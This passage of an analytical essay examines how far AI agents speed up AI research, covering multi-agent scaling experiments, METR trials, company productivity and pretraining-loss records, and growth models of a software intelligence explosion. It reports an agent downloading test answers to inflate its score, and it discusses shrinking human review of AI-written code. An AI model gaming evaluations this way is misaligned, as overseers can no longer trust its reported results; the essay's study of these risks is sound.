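Each added agent in these comparisons also got more computing power for its experiments. The AutoScientists figure comes from adding chips without adding agents, and the speedup there was smaller because the agents' thinking time did not shrink. Amdahl's law implies that thinking took about 30 percent of the time, so adding more chips could not have made the nine agents much more than three times as fast. Research with robots similarly needs equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), adding agents sharply cut the time to find a good training recipe,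 but each agent came with its own robot.

Nobody has measured an exponent for hundreds of agents on research tasks. The fall between 64 and 100 agents suggests that a single large team could have an exponent below zero at that size, but a company could avoid this by splitting the team into groups, as Wang and colleagues did. Groups that never exchange results are equivalent to independent attempts, and adding more of those improves results very slowly. It would be useful to test groups that occasionally share their best solutions but don't otherwise communicate.

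### From scored tasks to open-ended research

Experiments with a reliable score may make large teams look better than they would be in open-ended research. The formula for the best of N attempts applies only if somebody can tell which attempt is best. If judgments of quality are only correlated with true quality, the gain from picking the top-rated attempt is multiplied by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the top-rated of 100 attempts averages 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, which is less than the 1.54 expected from ten attempts with perfect scoring.

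In one AIRA2 test, unreliable scoring cancelled out the benefit of seven extra agents. The agents reported their own scores, using methods and data splits that varied from one solution to the next. Eight agents reached the 56.8th percentile in 24 hours, the same as one agent with reliable scoring, and did not improve over the next two days.

Agents also find ways to raise a score without doing the research. On a separate set of 20 tasks, AIRA2 beat the best recorded results on 11. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues audited the code, they found problems in five of those 11. In one case, the agent had downloaded the test answers and looked them up. More attempts make it more likely that at least one uses a trick like this, and a company that picks the attempt with the highest score will pick that one.

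People also chose every goal in these experiments, and Anthropic's agents relied on people for their starting directions. Anthropic says that Claude is still much worse than people at judging which goals to pursue. If agents choose problems poorly, even a large and efficient team of them could spend its time on the wrong ones.

In other ways, scored tasks understate what a large team could do. They put every agent on one problem, where the easy gains soon run out. On Parameter Golf, the ten specialists improved the score by 0.0079 in their first 200 trials but by only 0.0009 in the next 700, because ideas got harder to find, not because the agents worked together poorly. Some tasks also have a highest possible score. Two teams of 50 agents both scored the full 100 points on the network task, so adding agents could not have raised the score.

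Because a research company has many problems to work on, it could split a thousand agents into a hundred teams of ten, each on a different question. The copying that seems to hurt large teams would then matter much less. Output could grow almost in proportion to the number of agents, as long as the company had enough worthwhile questions and enough chips to test the answers. The results would still have to work together in one model, which none of these experiments tested.

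## Trials and company records: how much AI speeds up AI development

At an AI company, agents and people work in a shared codebase, and their results eventually have to be combined in one model. If most of the added labor is wasted because of scale, the company should make very little extra progress despite a great deal of extra work.

### A trial that found a slowdown

The best-known experiment on AI and programming found that AI made programmers slower. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on projects that they had contributed to for five years on average and that averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR decided at random for each one whether the developer could use AI tools.

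Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still thought it had cut it by 20 percent.

The size of the codebases may have contributed to the slowdown, since the AI tools had to search for information the developers already remembered. But the trial didn't compare large codebases with small ones, and the developers' familiarity with the code would have had the same effect.

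The trial's result is now dated, because it tested tools from early 2025. METR began a larger trial later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR didn't trust these estimates. Some developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were probably the ones where AI helped most. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. The true speedup was therefore probably larger than the measured one.

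METR has looked for methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. One study listed in METR's *Notes* used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code, but this approach gives only an upper bound on the productivity gain. People ask agents to do many tasks they would never have done by hand, so counting all the hours those tasks would have taken exaggerates the benefit.

### Eight times as much code

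AI companies claim the largest speedups. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, puts the share at over 90 percent by November. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

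Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. The overstatement could be large. For example, if engineers write the most useful code first, so that the second unit of code is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, then eight units are worth only about 2.7 times as much as one. Thomas Kwa of METR used standard economic assumptions to argue that the eightfold figure implies an uplift of more than twofold for individual researchers.

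In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, a model then in use inside the company, as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers overestimate such gains. If its staff overestimated as much as the developers in the 2025 trial did, the true figure would be about 2.7 times. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to different people using much better tools. METR (2026) had already criticized another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

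If diseconomies of scale limit a software company, output per engineer should fall as the company and its codebase grow. At the team exponents of 0.66 to 0.80 from human software projects, a tenfold increase in staff cuts output per person by 37 to 54 percent. Anthropic grew from a handful of founders in 2021 to hundreds of employees by 2024, yet code merged per engineer per day stayed constant during that time and then rose steeply. The constant rate makes a severe loss unlikely, but it doesn't prove that growth caused no loss, because early AI tools may have offset some of it. A company can also avoid some of the loss by splitting its staff into small teams that work on separate things.

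The later rise is weaker evidence about scale because it is in output per engineer, not per agent. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Output per agent could have fallen a lot while output per engineer kept rising, as long as each engineer had more agents.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's growing codebase is not making changes harder faster than the models are improving. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at the company rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. However, another copy of Claude judged success, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

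### Fast writing and slow review

Suppose a code change used to take ten hours of people's time: six to write it, two to review it, and two to decide what to build and to test the result. Amdahl's law then limits the overall speedup from writing code faster.

| | Writing | Review | Deciding and testing | Total hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Writing 8 times as fast | 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 4.75 | 2.1 |
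| Writing takes no time | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing 8 times as fast, review 4 times as fast | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.25 | 3.1 |

Once writing is eight times as fast, making review faster helps more than eliminating writing altogether.

With these numbers, Anthropic's engineers could not have merged eight times as much code while reviewing it as they did before. Reviewing eight changes would take 16 hours, and the engineers would have only ten hours for all their work. Either human review previously took less than an eighth of their time, or people now spend less time reviewing each line. The second explanation seems likely, at least in part. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, and Pistillo and colleagues quote a frontier company's warning that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

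Anthropic ran the automated reviewer on old code and estimated that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website before they reached users. That is impressive, since skilled engineers had missed all of them. But if a company merges eight times as much code with the same density of these bugs, and the reviewer catches a third, about 5.3 times as many still reach users as before. Agents may also fix bugs faster once they appear, which would help with upkeep as much as with incidents.

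AI-written code that passes automated tests still needs human review. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

Anthropic says that human review has already become a bottleneck. Its staff and models also produce far more ideas and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond. If that is typical, doubling the speed of the agents would finish a session only 11 percent faster, while removing the waiting would make it five times as fast. (A waiting session costs little if the person is busy directing others, so the company as a whole loses much less than this suggests.)

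This bottleneck comes from how fast people can read and decide. A company can remove it by letting AI do more of the reviewing and deciding, but it would then have to accept whatever risk comes with code that nobody has read. The coordination losses of large teams might appear only once this bottleneck is gone.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

More code doesn't necessarily mean better AI. A more direct measure of progress is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers then test it on text it hasn't seen:

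loss = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction gives a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of this measure and argued that AI companies should use it as a basis for shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

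The actual values are 0.904 for GPT-4o (2024) and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 40 percent to about 47 percent.

Adding chips at a steady rate would not produce this pattern. Under the usual scaling laws, loss depends on computing power roughly as

loss = floor + constant / compute^a

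with a well below 1. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor, so the yearly improvement shrinks if compute keeps growing at a constant percentage rate. An acceleration requires something more, such as faster growth in compute, better training methods or better data.

Loss fell much faster than before. If a diseconomy of scale were already cancelling the gains from additional AI labor, loss would have kept falling at its old pace or more slowly. The faster fall is evidence against such a diseconomy only if AI labor contributed to the improvement, and we can't establish that from the record.

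### Compute, data or AI labor

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem. A model known as Spud, from around March 2026, then incorporated two years of mostly human research at once, and OpenAI could quickly train larger models with computing power it already had. The dates fit, since the curve bends in February 2026. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default hypothesis.

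The figures before 2026 support part of this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The ratio of seven is therefore partly a result of dividing by a very slow rate of improvement. Mowshowitz also mentions that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons with the oldest models.

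Anthropic's record is a useful check because its progress never stalled to the same extent. The figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for an internal model in November, or about 0.043 a year. The second rate is roughly twice the first, but it may be too high because Mythos Preview is dated by its announcement and probably existed earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI use different test sets, so only the changes in pace are comparable.

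Larger training runs are not the obvious cause at Anthropic. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, often far fewer. But Anthropic still uses huge amounts of compute for experiments and for generating training data, so better methods may have come from more experiments as well as more labor.

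In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. A count of lines of training code could therefore miss most of the progress. AI labor could still play a large role, because agents can help filter and write training data.

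### Kaplan's objections to the measure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development.

Most importantly here, loss doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Companies now use large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. The gains show up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, with figures that 机器之心 reports.

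| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's models improved even while their loss barely changed, with the score rising by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less.

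Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse to stay under a limit, for example by changing the last phase of training, because customers don't pay for low loss. The third is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Both are objections to using loss as a legal or voluntary limit, so they don't undermine records from before any limit existed.

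The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling much faster but capability indices showed no break then. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggest models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so benchmark scores can rise for reasons unrelated to loss. It also reports that METR estimates the decline in loss sped up by a factor of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. A sevenfold speedup in the decline of loss does not imply that AI progress is seven times faster.

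### An outside estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

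METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speedup but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In August, Anthropic had publicly put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the assessment.

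The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, doubts that AI labor caused the faster improvement in Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reinforcement learning produced the first reasoning models. Agents were then too weak to do much research. Anthropic's models began improving faster, by a similar factor, only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted the same training method on a large scale a year after OpenAI.

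This explains the start of the acceleration well and is compatible with METR's comment about late 2025. It explains 2026 less well, because Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell faster that year, and reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and can't affect it. In Epoch AI's study of the earlier acceleration, one of four measures showed no speedup. That measure gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Benchmark scores may therefore speed up more than general ability does.

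### How much extra labor does a doubling need?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, worked backwards from the doubling in a personal essay. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats progress as the combined result of more training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. With s as the share of past progress that came from compute, the required speedup in methods is

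(2 − s) / (1 − s)

which is 2.5 if compute used to provide a third of the progress and 3 if it provided half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speedup is due to AI.

Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, the speedup in methods is the square root of the increase in labor. A two- to threefold speedup then requires four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises the labor requirement to about tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelvefold.

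The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, and 80 percent of the extra progress credited to AI, the same formulas imply only 2.2 to 2.7 times as much labor, less than the fourfold gain that staff reported in March.

So tenfold labor may be bringing only twofold progress, an exponent of about 0.3. In Cotra's calculation, limited compute and the exhaustion of easy improvements account for the whole gap, so the apparent severe diseconomy of scale does not require any coordination losses.

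Coordination losses matter at an earlier step, because they raise the number of agents needed to provide ten times the labor. Cotra stresses that a tenfold uplift means each researcher gets ten days of work done per day, and that a team of ten people would achieve less. At the exponents for human software teams, matching ten times the output of one worker would take 18 to 33 workers of equal speed and skill. At the rough exponent of 0.4 from Agensh, it would take more than 300. Fewer agents would be needed if they worked faster than people. Even 300 isn't an absurd number of AI agents, though running them would use a great deal of compute. The need for so many workers may be why Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much by hiring people.

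Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If coordination were close to capping Anthropic's research, METR should have seen signs of it. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR on this finding.

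### Measuring automation directly

Benchmark trends show faster research only after it has produced a better model, so METR (2026) calls them a lagging measure. Several other measures are meant to detect automation earlier.

Anthropic rates its research work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Pistillo and colleagues report that over 90 percent of the work is at or above the level where AI does large pieces of a task under close human direction. The share that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. These shares don't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

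OpenAI counted 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in its research organization in November 2026. This ratio measures the labor that goes into research, not the results, so it would keep rising as OpenAI used more agents, even if a diseconomy of scale made each additional agent nearly useless.

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a target loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Its past records roughly show how much human effort each improvement took, and by April 2026 four recent records were credited to AI agents, according to METR (2026). Anthropic runs a similar private test in which Claude speeds up a small training program. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic cautions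 that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program is and doesn't carry over to real training.

A model's choice of what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models to suggest a next step, given only the earlier work. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better about 20 percent of the time.

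None of these measures varies the number of agents while keeping everything else the same. A company could do this by randomly assigning either ten or a hundred agents to each of a set of similar projects and comparing how long they take to reach the same result. Anthropic, with 30,000 agents at work, could run that test on a larger scale than any outside researcher.

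## Growth models: when automated research leads to an intelligence explosion

Company records can show that AI research has sped up, but not whether it would keep speeding up once AI systems did all the work. Economists study that question with an equation for how research effort turns into new ideas. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies, and researchers now apply it to AI software. The team exponent and the size exponent both have counterparts in the equation, so it can show where the limits on scaling software projects would matter.

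### The growth law, term by term

With E for research effort, the law in Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, is

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software. It can be measured by how much research a given number of computer operations can do, so A doubles when a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ is the research exponent. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort makes progress twice as fast. β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as good improves at half the rate for the same effort.

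As long as people do the research, A and E are separate, and a company that wants more effort has to hire. Full automation ties them together. If the chips stay fixed and every researcher is an AI, effort is proportional to software quality, or E = c × A, where c stands for the stock of chips. Putting this into the law gives

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate of A rises as the software improves, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as the software improves. The condition for a software intelligence explosion is therefore that r = λ/β exceeds 1, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out. Nobody expects A to actually become infinite, because there must be a limit to what any program can do on a fixed set of chips, so r would have to fall below 1 at some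 point.

Forethought illustrates the condition with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 3 papers and the one after that takes 4.5, the three doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. If the second and third doublings take 6 and 18 papers instead, the three last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, which Forethought calls a fizzle.

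Software progress can be fast even if it eventually fizzles. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in slightly under a year, and progress continues to slow after that.

### Estimating r from history

Suppose software quality and research effort have both grown at steady rates. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, the fall in A^(−β) must exactly cancel the rise in E^λ, so

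β × (growth rate of A) = λ × (growth rate of E)

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E)

r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. Forethought's roughest estimate of r is about 4, because the typical family of computer algorithms became about 28 percent more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year.

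| Field | Central estimate of r | What counts as research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.8 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Authors |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Authors |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Authors |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Authors |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Programmers and graduates |
| The whole US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Research spending |

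All the estimates except the one for algorithms in general come from Epoch AI, which puts the most weight on the one for chess. That estimate is based on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate the gain from each update. It is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the data are compatible with values from about 0.5 to 1.1. For each of the four fields where the input is measured in authors, Epoch AI had only an average rate of software progress, which is effectively a single data point. The central estimates for those fields are above 1, but values below 1 can't be ruled out for any of them. For computer vision, the 90 percent range is 0.8 to 2.4.

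*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) updated the figures for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Only the 90 percent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1.

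Forethought thinks these figures leave out a lot, because most of them measure how cheaply a company can train a model of a given ability, not how much models' abilities have improved. Its best guess for r in AI software was 1 to 4. It lowered this to 0.5 to 2 because software progress may have depended on the rapid growth of computing power, which the scenario rules out. The final range straddles the threshold, so this evidence makes an explosion plausible, but neither likely nor unlikely.

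### Counting coordination costs twice

A reader of Brooks might accept an r of 1.4 for human researchers but argue that the true value must be lower because big teams are inefficient. That objection holds in the toy example. If two AI researchers together write 1.4 papers a month instead of 2, the second doubling takes 2.1 months instead of 1.5, and progress slows down instead of accelerating.

But the toy example starts from the number of papers that each doubling requires, and nobody knows that number for real software. Epoch AI compared the number of people who published in a field with how fast its software improved. Those people duplicated each other's experiments, sat in meetings and waited for reviews, and computer vision software still doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of their number. These delays and duplicated work had already slowed the progress used to estimate r, so lowering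 r again because of Brooks's law counts the same loss twice.

The historical data constrain the ratio of λ to β much better than they constrain either one. If evidence from software projects lowers the estimate of λ from 1 to 0.5, β must also fall from 0.71 to 0.36 for the law to still fit the history. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses the same reasoning to defend its method. When its simulation draws a high value for the returns to parallel work, it keeps r fixed and raises β to match.

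The size exponent drops out in a similar way. If better AI needs ever larger programs, and larger programs take more work to change, then improvements get harder as A rises. β includes this difficulty, which past researchers also faced as their codebases grew.

This argument covers only a constant loss, where output per researcher falls by the same percentage each time the number of researchers doubles. If the loss gets worse as the workforce grows, λ falls, and r falls with it. At an r of 1.2, a drop of one sixth in λ is enough to end the acceleration. At 1.9, λ would have to drop by almost half. The research fields in the table grew over years and across many separate organizations, so their history contains no test of a thousandfold increase inside one company.

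AI researchers may also coordinate better or worse than people. If sharing all knowledge between copies raised λ from 0.6 to 0.75 while β stayed at 0.5, r would rise from 1.2 to 1.5. If the copies instead kept pursuing the same few ideas, λ could fall below 0.5 and r below 1.

The argument is also weaker for estimates that don't count people. The chess estimate counts tests, and Ho and Whitfill's main estimates count papers. If twice as many researchers write less than twice as many papers, r doesn't include that loss, and part of the objection from scale is legitimate. For example, if the number of papers grew only as the 0.8 power of the number of researchers, an r of 1.2 per paper would be 0.96 per researcher.

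### How λ sets the speed

Even if λ has no effect on whether progress accelerates, it has a large effect on how fast everything happens. It determines the jump in speed when a company suddenly gains a lot of research labor. It also determines how long the later acceleration takes. Solving the law gives

time until blow-up = 1 / (g × (λ − β))

where g is the growth rate of software at the start. With r fixed, β is λ/r, so halving λ halves λ − β and doubles the time. The table assumes an r of 1.4. Its last column also assumes that, at the starting pace, software doubles in a month.

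| λ | β | Speedup from 1,000 times the labor | Time until blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1,000 times | 5 months |
| 0.80 | 0.57 | 251 times | 6 months |
| 0.64 | 0.46 | 83 times | 8 months |
| 0.49 | 0.35 | 30 times | 10 months |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 5.6 times | 20 months |

The values 0.49 and 0.64 are the ends of the lower range of team exponents from the 201 GitHub projects, and 0.80 is the top of the higher range.

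A low λ would add more time than the last column implies, because it also lowers the starting pace. Suppose software doubled every six months before automation, and automation then multiplied the company's labor by a thousand. The blow-up would come after 17 days at a λ of 0.64 and after 64 days at 0.49. Neither is a realistic forecast, since a large training run takes longer than that, but they show that a modest difference in λ can change the timing almost fourfold without changing whether the blow-up happens.

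A low λ also makes progress slow more gradually in a fizzle. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before if λ is 1, but only 16 percent longer if λ is 0.5.

Forecasts of an explosion often depend on a value of λ that gets little emphasis. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at its estimated level and no other constraint applied, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They start from today's pace, with software doubling every 4.5 months, and leave out any initial jump. They average the exponents for Ho and Whitfill's three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01.

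A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It would mean that doubling the researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, whereas Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold acceleration would take roughly three years, which would still be dramatic but would give governments about twice as long to respond.

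### Why a team exponent is only a stand-in for λ

Team exponents from software projects are tempting substitutes for historical estimates of λ because the historical data barely constrain it. Erdil and colleagues found that adding a measure of research effort often doesn't improve the law's fit to the data. In those cases they can't reject a λ of zero, which would mean that research has no effect on progress. The problem is probably bad data, but a value for λ still has to come from another source.

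The team exponent in repository studies is based on counts of code changes, while λ concerns discoveries. Because a duplicated discovery adds nothing, λ is lower than the team exponent.

Other differences make λ higher. A team exponent describes people sharing one codebase, but a research company can assign many small teams to separate questions and test ideas in short scripts first.

It isn't obvious which effect is larger. A λ between 0.4 and 0.8 seems to me a reasonable working assumption, but the studies don't establish it.

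### Forethought's forecast

Forethought used the law to simulate what happens after full automation, with the stock of chips held fixed. It estimates about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would take place within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

The simulation draws four numbers at random thousands of times:

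| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Returns to parallel labor (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

To estimate the median for r, Forethought started from 1.4, the value for computer vision, and raised it to 4 to allow for more capable models and for improvements after pretraining. It then lowered it to 1.2, mostly because the number of chips would no longer be growing and because r should fall as software approaches its limits. Most of these adjustments are informed guesses, and they are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold.

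The headline forecast depends less on r than one might expect. Forethought assumes that software has provided half of recent progress, so three years of progress in one year requires software to average six times its old pace. The initial speedup is equally likely to fall in each doubling between 2 and 32, so it has about a 60 percent chance of exceeding 6. Ten years of progress in one year requires software to average 20 times its old pace, and the initial speedup has a 17 percent chance of exceeding 20. These figures are close to the simulation's results of 57 and 18 percent. Runs that speed up later and runs that slow down later seem to roughly cancel out, so the forecast depends mostly on the initial speedup.

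That jump is where parallel work matters. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast, for 900 times the labor. It treats the two kinds of increase differently. Thinking faster doesn't cause any duplication, so only the limited supply of experiments reduces its value, and labor gets an exponent of 0.5. Extra copies also get in each other's way. For them, Forethought multiplies 0.5 by a λ of 0.6, which gives the 0.3 in the table:

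30^0.5 × 30^0.3 = 5.5 × 2.8 ≈ 15

Having 900 times the labor would produce a speedup of only about 8 if it all came from extra copies, compared with 30 if it all came from faster thinking.

Using exponents estimated from software teams barely changes this result. Replacing the λ of 0.6 with 0.49 or 0.64 gives a speedup of 13 or 16, respectively. Even the rough 0.4 from Agensh gives 11, which is more than the median of 8 that Forethought adopted out of caution. An AI company is less constrained by Brooks's law if much of its extra labor comes from speed. The evidence for the speedup itself is the weaker part of the estimate, and includes a survey of just five researchers.

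### Better researchers instead of more researchers

In the basic law, a better researcher counts as some number of ordinary ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that this can't be right for AI research, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

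The paper therefore splits AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much research AI gets from each unit of computing on those tasks. Efficiency gains act like an increase in the number of AI researchers, and these are the gains that Brooks's law would limit. Capability gains open up tasks that no number of copies of a weaker AI could have done.

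The AI Futures Model has a separate term for research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that built the model, asked AI researchers how much faster progress would be with the best human taste than with median taste, and the central answer was 3.7 times. With Forethought's exponent of 0.3 for parallel labor, a company would need about 78 times as many researchers to get the same gain.

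Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable without adding researchers to coordinate, so it could in principle sustain an intelligence explosion even if extra copies were nearly useless. But the figure of 3.7 is based on opinions rather than measurements, and there is hardly any data on how quickly AI acquires taste. Anthropic has tested how well AI chooses the next research step, but only for individual decisions within a session, not for a whole research program.

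### Loops through other companies and industries

A software intelligence explosion is the narrowest version of the feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper) models a broader version, in which several research sectors help each other. For example, better software speeds up research on chips, and better chips speed up research on software. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of loop together outweigh diminishing returns.

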